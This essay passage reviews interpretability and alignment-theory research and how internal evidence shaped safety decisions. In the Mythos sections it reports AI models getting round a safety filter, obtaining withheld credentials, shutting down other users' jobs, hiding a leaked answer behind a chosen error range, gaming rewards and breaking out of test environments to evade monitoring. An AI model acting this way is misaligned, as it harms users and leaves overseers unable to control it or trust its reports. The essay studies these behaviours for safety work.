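In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) tested whether networks do this. They trained a small transformer on text from Mess3, a process with three hidden states that prints the letters A, B and C. An observer's belief about the current state is three probabilities that add up to 1, so it can be plotted as a point in a triangle. Each letter moves the belief into one of three smaller, distorted copies of the triangle. After two letters it is in one of nine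 still smaller copies within those three, and so on. The possible beliefs therefore form a fractal, which Shai and colleagues could calculate without looking at the network.

They then recorded the 64 activations in the network's last layer for every possible input and fitted a linear formula to convert these activations into the correct beliefs. The result closely resembled the fractal. It appeared gradually during training, and it remained when they fitted the formula to 20% of the inputs and tested it on the rest. When they shuffled the beliefs among the inputs, every point collapsed to the centre of the triangle, so the fitting alone did not produce the fractal.

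In a second process, which outputs two random digits and then their XOR, many different beliefs lead to the same next-digit prediction. The network still represented these beliefs differently, but only across all its layers combined. Distances between beliefs explained 95% of the variation in distances between their representations, while distances between next-digit predictions explained 31%. The network did not have to store beliefs in this simple linear way, since a transformer built by hand solves the same task perfectly without doing so.

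Theorists rarely predict such an intricate pattern in a network and then find it. But the processes had at most five hidden states and three symbols, and the experiment showed that beliefs were present but not how the network updated them. *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) proposed an algorithm by which attention could update them.

### From toy processes to language models

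The number of hidden states behind ordinary text is a serious obstacle, because a full belief over them would need far more numbers than a network has activations. Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers learn factored representations*, suggest how networks might get around this. They combined five independent processes, each with a three-dimensional hidden state, into one stream of tokens. Tracking every combination would take 3⁵ − 1 = 242 dimensions, but tracking each process separately would take only 5 × 2 = 10. The trained transformers used about 10, even when they had room for all 242. When the processes were not quite independent, so that tracking them separately lost some accuracy, the networks still learned the separate representation first and added dimensions later. *Beliefs in feedback* (2026) extends this work to agents that interact, and cites a warning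 that a model can pass standard tests for a world model even though its representation of the world is incoherent.

In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) looked for the same patterns in six open language models with up to 9 billion parameters. They gave the models 20,000-token prompts made of letters generated by 40 hidden processes, 30 of them newly invented. A linear formula recovered the correct beliefs with an R² of 0.83 to 0.99, where 1 means perfect recovery. When the researchers edited a model's activations to represent a different belief, its predictions changed to match, but inserting a random belief did not have this effect.

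These scores probably overstate how precisely the models track the processes. For most types of process, text with only short-range patterns also gave surprisingly high scores. The 9-billion-parameter model typically predicted the next letter about as well as a simple predictor that uses only the previous three to five letters. Balcells and colleagues also chose processes that the models could predict well.

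The fit was weaker in text that looked like English. In *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, Jerpelea (2026) had one language model write ordinary text while steering each token with one of eight SAE features. A hidden process determined the feature, usually keeping the current one and occasionally moving to a neighbour on a ring. A new 110-million-parameter model, trained only on this text, tracked the correct beliefs with an R² of 0.49. A control model scored 0.41, although the feature in its training text jumped to any of the other seven instead of to a neighbour. Most of the score therefore came from recognising the current feature, and only a little from learning which feature was likely to come next.

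There is better evidence that the model had learned the ring itself. Jerpelea averaged the model's activations for each of the eight features and checked how well each of the 2,520 possible circular orders fitted the averages. The true order fitted best.

This theory is hard for a safety team to apply because theorists need to know the hidden process before they can calculate the correct beliefs. They chose the process in all these experiments, but nobody can write down the one behind human language. A model might represent a belief such as "my developers are testing me" in a similar way, but theorists cannot yet predict what that representation would look like.

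### Tiny networks without full explanations

The Alignment Research Center's matching sampling principle is a much stricter standard, because it requires researchers to deduce a network's accuracy from its weights using no more compute than they would need to estimate it by testing. ARC's *AlgZoo*, released in 2026, is a collection of networks with 8 to 1,408 parameters that perform simple tasks, such as finding the position of the second-largest number in a list.

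ARC can fully explain the smallest network it describes for that task, a 10-parameter network that handles lists of two numbers. The network multiplies each number by a weight and compares the results, and the weights depend on which of six regions the input falls in. The answer is always right in four regions, and in the other two the weights match to within about 1 part in 2,048, so the network errs only when the numbers are nearly equal. From this, ARC calculates an error rate of 1 in 2π × 2,048, or about 1 in 13,000, which is very close to the rate it measured.

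ARC judges whether an explanation is complete by adding up, in bits, the coincidences it relies on and comparing the total with how much selection went into training. In this case the count was 14 bits for checking the signs and sizes of the weights, 4 for comparing coefficients in the four easy regions, and 22 for the two near-matches. ARC considers the total of 40 bits plausible for what training had to achieve. Checking regions one by one does not work for larger networks, because the number of regions grows exponentially with depth.

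The largest network ARC more or less understands has 32 parameters. The next one it studied in depth has 432 parameters, reads ten numbers and is right 95.3% of the time. Five of its 16 neurons track maxima, such as the largest number so far or the largest excluding one recent number. ARC's researchers used this idea to build a 22-neuron network by hand that scores 99%. But they couldn't match most of the trained network's neurons to those in their own version, or use what they knew to make a good estimate of the trained network's accuracy. In August 2026, *Miniature mathematical mysteries* (Hilton, 2026) still described such networks as "remarkably challenging to fully interpret".

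A model with a billion parameters is more than two million times larger than the one on which ARC failed to meet its standard. Researchers can learn useful things about a model without meeting that standard, as the work on beliefs shows. But a guarantee that no dangerous mechanism remains requires something close to it.

Learning theorists have measured much larger networks, but it is less clear what their measurements show. *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (Ji, Wang and Sun, 2026) cites work by others on language models with up to 6.9 billion parameters and on a 9-billion-parameter reward model, which grades answers during training. By comparison, Cammarata reports that Goodfire has studied neurons in models with trillions of parameters.

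Ji and colleagues also found a problem with the standard method for estimating the learning coefficient, which disturbs the weights and measures how much the loss rises. At this scale, the usual settings move each weight by several times its own size and change the model's predictions. If researchers restrict the movement enough to preserve the predictions, the estimate reflects only the method's starting assumptions.

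They therefore developed a more careful measurement and tried it on Pythia-1B, a model with about a billion parameters, at 154 points during its training. They had already used interventions to identify the parts of the model that match brackets. When a part became more important to this task, the curvature of the loss around its weights tended to change too, with a typical correlation of 0.51. But much of this change was a trend across the whole model, which limits how well curvature can show where a new ability is forming. Another measure was more specific to each part, but it didn't track the growth of parts that had already joined the bracket-matching circuit.

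### MIRI's change of course

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which gave agent foundations its name, no longer expects the theory to arrive in time. In January 2024, *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* (2024) announced that MIRI would put policy and public communication before technical research. MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) explains that the organisation had become more pessimistic about anyone solving alignment in time, and relatively more hopeful that governments would agree to halt the most advanced AI development for a very long time. The release of ChatGPT had made people, including policymakers, more willing to discuss the risk of extinction.

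By the end of 2024, MIRI considered an extinction-level catastrophe extremely likely unless governments suspended frontier research (MIRI, 2024). It still supported some alignment work, though a member of its communications team described this as "much less than before".

MIRI had good reason to want its own programme to succeed, so its pessimism deserves some weight. But its decision also reflects views about politics and how soon dangerous AI will arrive that other theorists may not share. In *Returning to ARC*, ARC's executive director planned to spend most of the next six months on its theoretical agenda and expected the organisation to grow rapidly.

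How much theorists give up by doing theory also depends on what they would do otherwise. A reader who welcomed the *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* wondered whether staff recruited for their technical knowledge could switch to policy and outreach. A mathematician who would be poor at policy gives up little by continuing to prove theorems, but one who could help build monitoring for deployed models gives up more.

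Forecasts of when AI research will be automated vary enough to support either choice. In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI set a target of having an automated AI researcher by March 2028. The Decoder reported in May 2026 that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, put the chance of an AI system building its successor without human involvement at roughly 30% by 2027 and 60% by the end of 2028. At the slow end, the Forecasting Research Institute reported in June 2026 that its median expert expected artificial general intelligence around 2050, assuming it comes this century. Those experts were forecasting AI that outperforms most professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, which is harder to achieve than automating AI research.

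### Can AI systems do the theory?

AI systems that can do research might also speed up the theory. In October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an unreleased model. Many came with proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and OpenAI warned that the rest could contain errors. Anthropic's August 2026 work on automated alignment researchers suggests that alignment problems with a clear score are also becoming cheaper to solve.

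AI that can write proofs could help theorists more than most other safety researchers. Theorists don't need access to a company's models, and they can rely on a checked proof even if they don't yet trust the AI that wrote it. If proofs took much less work, theorists could also use them to choose definitions. Someone with ten candidate definitions of deception could work out what follows from each and discard those with absurd consequences, which might now take years.

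A program could even grade attempts at some theoretical problems, such as ARC's challenge to meet its standard on the 432-parameter network. But ARC has yet to define the "mechanistic" methods it wants, so an AI system could score well by using a disguised form of sampling, and a person would have to detect this.

Choosing definitions is harder to automate than proving theorems because there is no automatic test of whether a definition is a good one. A checker can confirm that a system never deceives anyone under a given definition, but not that the definition covers the cases people fear. MATS, a training programme for safety researchers, says of one theory project that someone with deep mathematical knowledge but no philosophy might struggle to see which assumptions and theorems are useful. Today's AI systems may be similarly stronger in mathematics than in philosophy, since developers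 can train them on computer-checked proofs but have no such signal for philosophical judgement.

Suppose a theory needs 20 years of human work, 12 on proofs and calculations and 8 on finding the right concepts. If AI makes the first part ten times faster and leaves the second unchanged, the total falls by a little more than half, to 1.2 + 8 = 9.2 years. Suppose a more capable AI system also takes 20 years to build, but 18 of them go to work whose results are easy to score. If AI makes that work ten times faster, the total falls to 1.8 + 2 = 3.8 years. The theory would arrive sooner than it would without AI, but later relative to the systems it is meant to make safe.

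The numbers are invented, and AI systems may become good at finding concepts too. For now, automation should help most where theorists have already stated a precise goal, as ARC has for its small networks. It helps less with defining what a goal is or what human values are.

### Does understanding networks help people build stronger ones?

Safety research can speed up AI progress and so leave less time to make AI safe. *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?* (Hobbhahn and Chan, 2023) describes three ways this could happen. Researchers might discover a change that makes networks easier to understand and more capable, their findings might inspire others to design better networks, or their tools might help developers improve models faster.

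Hobbhahn and Chan knew of no attempt to make networks more interpretable that had also made them more capable. But two papers on capabilities had cited research on induction heads as a core motivation, and the papers' authors confirmed this. According to *Interpretability Externalities Case Study*, Hobbhahn and Chan wrote their post partly because of worry about a new architecture, H3 (short for Hungry Hungry Hippos). A commenter on the post gave another architecture, Hyena, as a further example.

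*Interpretability Externalities Case Study* quotes a commenter who knows of no advance credited to interpretability that has contributed to state-of-the-art systems. The commenter warns against taking much comfort from this, because few advances of any kind last and a single one that did could have a large effect.

Interpretability appears to have led to more improvements when it is defined more broadly. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* includes the study of attention mechanisms, much of it informal, and credits that work with "numerous fundamental improvements". Cammarata's experiments suggest that efforts to help a network learn can also make it easier to interpret, since changes intended to help the deep layers of an image classifier learn also made its neurons readable. If readable networks tend to learn well, researchers who find out what makes a network readable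 may often find out how to improve it.

Hobbhahn and Chan suspect that an interpretability finding helps capabilities roughly in proportion to how much it helps alignment. If so, interpretability research may have avoided doing harm so far only because it has had little success. One researcher they consulted thought that aligning a model properly would require people to understand language models well enough to write one as good as GPT-2 by hand. He expected such understanding to carry a high risk of large capability gains.

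The main reply is that research that helps both alignment and capabilities can still be worthwhile if it helps alignment more. Suppose alignment is ten years away and dangerous AI is five. A discovery that saves alignment three years and capabilities six months reduces the gap from five years to two and a half. The gap stays the same if the discovery saves each of them a year, and grows if it saves capabilities more time than alignment. Nanda told Hobbhahn and Chan that he expected real understanding to help both, but considered it far better on balance than most capabilities work. Hobbhahn and Chan add that if systems are going to improve anyway, it may be safer if they improve through understanding than through scale and trial and error. However, developers could soon modify a readable design until nobody understood it.

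This reply works less well for theories of learning. Their clearest practical success so far, the rule for transferring learning rates, helps anyone who trains large models, but the benefit to alignment is still only hoped for. Agent foundations has less of this problem, because companies don't build AI systems from its theorems.

Better understanding can also lead people to use AI more widely. The FAS policy memo *Accelerating AI Interpretability To Promote U.S. Technological Leadership* recommends that the U.S. government fund interpretability partly so that it can deploy advanced systems in high-stakes work, including national security. Wider use is a benefit if interpretability tools show which systems are reliable, but if they only make systems look reliable, they would weaken the distrust that now slows deployment.

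Hobbhahn and Chan recommend deciding case by case whether to publish. They would freely publish a new probe or another example of a known kind of circuit, but would first show a basic insight into how networks work to a small group of trusted people. Nate Soares preferred a large community that shares its results internally and promises not to use them for capabilities until people understand intelligence much better. One commenter who favoured keeping results within a single research group admitted that he had no good answer for independent researchers. Nanda and Casper both thought the earlier choice of project matters more, and that researchers should usually avoid projects too dangerous to publish.

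## Do findings from inside models change safety decisions?

Interpretability makes AI systems safer only if someone acts on the findings. A developer could delay a release, retrain the model, limit who may use it or keep it away from the company's own computers, and a government could require any of these. Internal evidence is decisive if people would have chosen differently without it. It is supporting evidence if they already had sufficient reason for their decision and it made them more confident. Sometimes it only explains a model's behavior after people have responded to it.

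Whether evidence changes a decision depends partly on how much people trust it. Suppose a company will delay a release if it thinks the chance of serious misalignment is above 5%. After behavioural tests, it estimates the chance at 2%. It then runs a detector that catches 80% of misaligned models and wrongly flags 5% of sound ones. A clean result does not change the decision, but an alarm raises the estimate to about 25%, which is enough for a delay. But if the managers suspect that the detector wrongly flags 40% of sound models, the same alarm raises their estimate only to about 4%, and they release the model.

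### Why evidence may have to rest on behaviour

Ryan Greenblatt argues in Redwood Research's *To be legible, evidence of misalignment probably has to be behavioral* (2025) that people will rarely trust internal evidence enough to make large sacrifices because of it. He imagines that researchers train an addition to a model to report honestly what the model expects to happen. It reports that a proposed action would have very bad consequences, and that this is unlikely to be an accident. Nobody can see how the action would cause them, even after an explanation. Greenblatt doubts that this would persuade the relevant people to stop using the model, even if the method had excellent support from theory and experiment. He expects the same if researchers decode deceptive reasoning from the activations, or if a deception probe becomes more active when they offer the model a fake chance to escape.

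Greenblatt's claim is about what will persuade people, and internal evidence could still be correct even if it doesn't persuade them. The people who make expensive decisions usually can't check an interpretability method, but they can read a transcript in which an agent deletes the record of what it did. Greenblatt accepts that a combination of internal and behavioral evidence could be enough, such as when a model's decoded reasoning looks malign and also predicts what the model does.

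The argument implies that a very capable system could take harmful actions without leaving any evidence that would convince people, if those actions are too subtle for people to understand even when other AI systems help explain them.

Greenblatt still sees several uses for internal tools. They could help investigators find an input on which the model does something plainly bad. Investigators would have to show that they had not searched too hard, because with enough effort they might make any model look misaligned. If an AI system sabotaged a research project, internal evidence could help establish whether the sabotage was deliberate. Employees who found the evidence convincing could change how they monitor the model without having to persuade anyone to stop using it. Researchers could use a robust detector to compare ways of removing misalignment, though one reader worried that this would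 select for misalignment that the detector misses. A company could also commit in advance, perhaps by contract, to act on a particular kind of alarm.

If he is right, internal evidence should mostly affect decisions that require little sacrifice or that a few insiders can make on their own. Developers published enough about their decisions in 2026 for a first comparison.

### The decisions about Claude Mythos Preview

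Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview contains an unusually long analysis of the model's internals. The card and a later company account describe four decisions about the model.

| Decision | Main reason | Internal evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Allow an early version into the company's own coding tools | A 24-hour review found no sign of coherent misaligned goals | One of about a dozen sets of checks included steering |
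| Undo three days of training | The model's outputs showed that it was gaming its rewards | None mentioned |
| Repair some training tasks | Monitoring of SAE features had brought up problems | Probably decisive in some cases |
| Offer the finished model only to selected partners | The model could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers | Not among the main reasons |

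The last decision was the most expensive, and Anthropic based it largely on capabilities that testers can measure by giving the model tasks. The company considered Mythos Preview its best-aligned model so far, but thought it probably also posed the greatest alignment risk of any of its models, because a more capable model can do more damage on the rare occasions when it misbehaves.

In the new 24-hour review, Anthropic's researchers ran their automated audit twice, once normally and once while suppressing the model's recognition of tests, and security staff tried to get the model to steal its own weights. Anthropic then let its employees use the model, and the worst behaviour came to light only after that. For instance, the model obtained credentials that staff had deliberately withheld, and it shut down every user's evaluation jobs when one researcher had asked it to stop a single job.

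Anthropic blames the situations it tested. Its automated auditor could not convincingly imitate very long working sessions, the bad actions were rare, and few people had access during the review. Steering could not make up for these limits. It may show how a model would behave if it did not recognise a test, but only in the situations testers create.

In February 2026 Anthropic changed a model's training tasks and went back to a version from before the model had learned certain habits, which people could see in the text it wrote. Anthropic explains that the model had begun to address notes to "the reviewer" in tasks where nobody had mentioned one, and that it piled up disclaimers to collect a reward meant for honesty.

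Evidence from inside models had its clearest effect on individual training tasks. Anthropic's researchers regularly sampled transcripts from training and measured how active SAE features were for concepts such as deception and unsafe behaviour. They flagged a transcript if a feature's highest activation fell in the top 1% relative to a reference set. A Claude-based program then grouped the flagged transcripts and discarded those in which the model was merely reading or writing fiction about the concept. People reviewed the most worrying groups.

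In one flagged case, a bug had left the model without a tool for deleting files, so it emptied them instead. While it was reasoning about this workaround, a feature for guilt over wrongdoing became active. The result was valid, so checking the outcome would have revealed no problem. But rewarding that result might have taught the model to ignore restrictions even when it represented doing so as wrong.

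Anthropic reports that it sometimes fixed problems found in this way, and that it never trained the model directly on the feature activations. A text-based review of several hundred thousand training transcripts was also under way, so some of the problems might have been found anyway. As Greenblatt's argument would suggest, these decisions were easy to make, because an engineer can repair a faulty task without first proving that the model is dangerous.

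### Checking whether tests can be trusted

Anthropic also used the model's internals to judge how far it could rely on its behavioural tests. Its researchers translated the model's activations into English with a tool related to activation oracles. The translations suggested that the model internally represented the possibility of a test in about 29% of test conversations. In 465 transcripts of real coding work inside the company, the researchers found such signs in only seven of the model's roughly 2,700 turns. A separate probe for the same awareness agreed only weakly with the translations, so the exact rate is doubtful.

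The researchers then suppressed this awareness in an earlier version of the model, as they had done with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Misaligned behaviour increased moderately, mainly because the model cooperated more with people who wanted to misuse it. The rate was still lower than for Claude Opus 4.6 without steering, and no transcript scored above 4 out of 10 for deception.

This is close to the use Greenblatt recommends, because steering produces transcripts that people can read and judge. The researchers also partly addressed his worry about searching too hard by steering the model with unrelated directions as a control and keeping the steering strength low enough to avoid degraded or strange outputs.

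Anthropic concluded that it had a reasonably comprehensive understanding of how the model behaves in unusual situations, partly because the rate of awareness was low enough. The internal evidence supported this conclusion, which also rested on much else. Suppressing awareness was still a real test, because Anthropic would have had good reason to distrust its audit if the model had then deceived people often.

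### What the model knew when it misbehaved

Staff and automated monitors usually noticed the incidents inside the company by watching what the model did. Interpretability researchers later studied what the model had represented at the time.

In one case, an early version of the model was instructed not to read database records that contained the answer to its task. While fixing something else, it wrote a search that was too broad, and the answer appeared. It submitted that number with an error range chosen to look "tight but not implausibly tight". No worrying features were active when it wrote the search, but features for cheating became active once it had the answer. The model's written reasoning had already revealed the concealment, but the features added evidence that the broad search was an accident. This suggests repairing access to the database as well as training the model to disclose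 what it has seen.

In another incident, a safety filter stopped the model from writing a dangerous permission setting into a script. The model accepted that the filter was right, then planned to leave a place where the user could add the setting later. Features for secrecy and policy violations became active, but the translated activations described the workaround as legitimate. Anthropic interprets this to mean that the model represented itself as bypassing a check without regarding this as wrong. Someone who saw only the features might have concluded that the model knew it was doing wrong.

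An active feature may not be pushing the model towards the action. In a third session, the model searched a running program's memory for credentials while a feature for unsafe code was active. Strengthening this feature made the search less likely because the model refused more often, but so did weakening it, because the model no longer considered the idea. The feature seems to represent both the risky action and disapproval of it. The researchers were also surprised to find that directions for peaceful and relaxed states made destructive actions more likely, apparently because the model deliberated less.

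These experiments reveal causes that nobody could have read from the transcripts, but the researchers found it harder to turn them into a remedy. They could not easily connect changes in particular features to the changes in behaviour from training. In some cases, they found the source of bad behaviour by searching the training data for phrases or commands that appeared in it. A developer deciding which data to remove may therefore learn more from a text search than from the activations.

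Anthropic adjusted the training several times with such behaviour in mind, and saw none of the severe incidents in the final version. But evidence of awareness does not by itself stop a release, as later models show. Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 still sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goals, and that interpretability indicated it was aware of transgressing as it did so. The company still offered the model to selected partners, and to the public with more safeguards as Claude Fable 5. It did the same in September 2026 with Claude Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1, where the additional safeguards cover high-risk subjects such as biology and cybersecurity. Anthropic decided who could use which version largely on the basis of what outsiders might do with the model.

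### Responding before the motive is known

On 30 July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. The models were taking cybersecurity tests without their usual safeguards, and a mistake in an outside company's test environment had left them connected to the internet. Days later, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of the institute's tests.

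The right remedy depends on whether the models believed the systems they attacked were real. If they thought everything was a simulation, testers should describe the environment more accurately. If they knew the systems were real, their training is more clearly at fault.

By 31 August, Anthropic had reached a preliminary view that combined these explanations. Testers had told the models that they were in a simulation, and the models may have interpreted signs of the real internet in ways that let them keep believing this. The models were also recklessly willing to do harm to solve a test. The tests had contributed too, since one fictional target shared its name with a real website. Anthropic's researchers were still trying to establish how far the models realised where they were, by rerunning them with small changes to the environment and inspecting their internal states.

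By then, the company had already paused cyber tests of unreleased models and stopped its riskier training tasks for several weeks. It had built a classifier that blocks attempts to escape from a test environment and alerts a person. It had also asked outside testers to write "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access". These precautions make sense whether the models were confused or reckless, so the company didn't need to know which before taking them.

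To look for a deeper cause, Anthropic trained a model on 80 real training tasks in which cheating was possible. In simulations, this model broke out of its test environment, attacked other computer systems and tried to evade monitoring so that it could cheat. Neither the same model before this training nor several of Anthropic's public models misbehaved as much. This is good evidence that rewarding cheating can produce such behaviour, and people can assess it without knowing anything about activations. Anthropic does not think cheating in training was the only cause of the real incidents.

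Anthropic's assessment of the risk changed over the same weeks. It said in the system card for Claude Opus 5, published on 24 July, that it had rated the alignment risk from Claude Fable 5 as very low. Three weeks later, it published a risk report. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's commentary on that report, the rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings rose from "very low" to "low". The timing suggests that the incidents contributed, though the models had also become more capable.

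In September 2026 Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. This reason was also behavioural, and someone could discover the problem without looking at activations. White-box work may have contributed without being reported.

Investigators can sometimes also learn about motives from behaviour. METR, an independent evaluation organisation, studied how OpenAI's agents acted, reasoned and collaborated when they attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July. It concluded in August that the agents seemed to be mainly trying to understand how their test's scorer worked.

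These cases fit Greenblatt's prediction but are weak evidence for it. In each case, people could already see bad behaviour, so no company had to decide whether to act on warning signs found only inside a well-behaved model. The record may also understate what internal monitoring achieves, because if researchers fix a training task before it teaches a model to deceive people, there is no incident to report.

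### What company policies require

A company could give evidence from inside its models more weight by deciding in advance how to respond to it. The May 2026 version of Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of dated safety goals, included a goal to systematically assess its models' alignment by October. The assessments would "incorporate findings from our interpretability research", and the company would test its methods on deliberately misaligned models. The goal did not name any interpretability finding that would delay a release or trigger further training.

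In October, a month after releasing Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic reviewed its progress toward the goal. It wrote that interpretability had become an important part of its alignment assessments and that all its recent system cards included interpretability evidence. It had tested its arguments on misaligned models less extensively than intended. It then retired the goal in its current form while it considered which goals would help alignment most. Anthropic now routinely uses interpretability in its assessments, and its interpretability team has since made safety work a priority, but the public roadmap no longer sets a goal that requires this use.

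According to the same update, Anthropic tried a new review of its training data, found that it revealed nothing its existing checks had missed, and stopped running it routinely. The company could usefully judge interpretability the same way if its assessors wrote down their conclusions about each model before seeing the white-box results.

Interpretability could also contribute to a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The roadmap asserts that Anthropic's assessments and monitoring are enough to make the case that the risk of catastrophic sabotage is very low. A simple version of such an argument might have three steps:

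1. The model behaves well in tests.
2. It would behave similarly in real use.
3. Monitors would catch the remaining failures before they caused a catastrophe.

Internal evidence is mostly relevant to the second step. If a model still behaves well when researchers suppress its recognition of tests, it is less likely to be behaving well only because it is being tested. But the second step also requires tests that resemble real use, which the 24-hour review of Mythos Preview lacked.

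The argument might hold without any internal evidence if the monitors in the third step were very reliable. That reliability is harder to claim for a model such as GPT-6 Astra, whose written reasoning reveals less, so its developers would have to depend more on the second step, despite the limits of clean readings.

### Who can check the findings?

Companies mostly interpret their own models. Government bodies and other outside groups tested Claude Mythos Preview before its release, but Anthropic describes the outside contributions to its alignment assessment as behavioural. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* uses the finding that features for concealment were active during some of the model's misbehaviour. The institute has to rely on Anthropic's interpretation of its own model for that evidence.

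Outsiders have no way to check what Anthropic reports finding inside its models. They need not suspect it of hiding results, since it has published plenty that reflect badly on its models, but they cannot repeat the analysis. Researchers with a model's weights can train a different SAE, test another explanation or choose other episodes to examine, as they often do with open models such as Llama and Qwen. With a closed model, they see only the features and transcripts that the company selected. A second analysis could change the conclusion, because two careful analysts can find different circuits in the same network. Outsiders who can only send prompts to a model can at least try to reproduce its behaviour, which gives regulators and rival companies another reason to prefer behavioural evidence.

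Anthropic has promised to embed independent evaluators who will have deeper access to its models and internal information than outside evaluators usually get. By 15 December 2026, it plans to propose how governments could support such work, including who should pay for it, what access evaluators need and how they can stay independent. It also planned to work with METR on a review of the summer's incidents. Access to documents and staff would not be enough for embedded evaluators to check the company's white-box findings, because that requires recording and editing a model's activations.

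A government could also require companies to disclose how they use interpretability before a release. The FAS memo discusses this idea, which it takes from Amodei, but says that disclosure would probably not be enough to rank companies' efforts and that it may be too early for standard measures. It still recommends that federal agencies prefer interpretable systems for high-stakes work, by counting a lack of understanding of a system as a cost when they compare bids.

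Agencies would need a way to measure interpretability to apply this preference, and a poor measure could reward the wrong thing. For example, a supplier might submit clear descriptions of thousands of features, but SAEs can produce descriptions that work about as well for a network with random weights. A rule that gave independent evaluators access to the model's weights would not require officials to agree on a measure beforehand.
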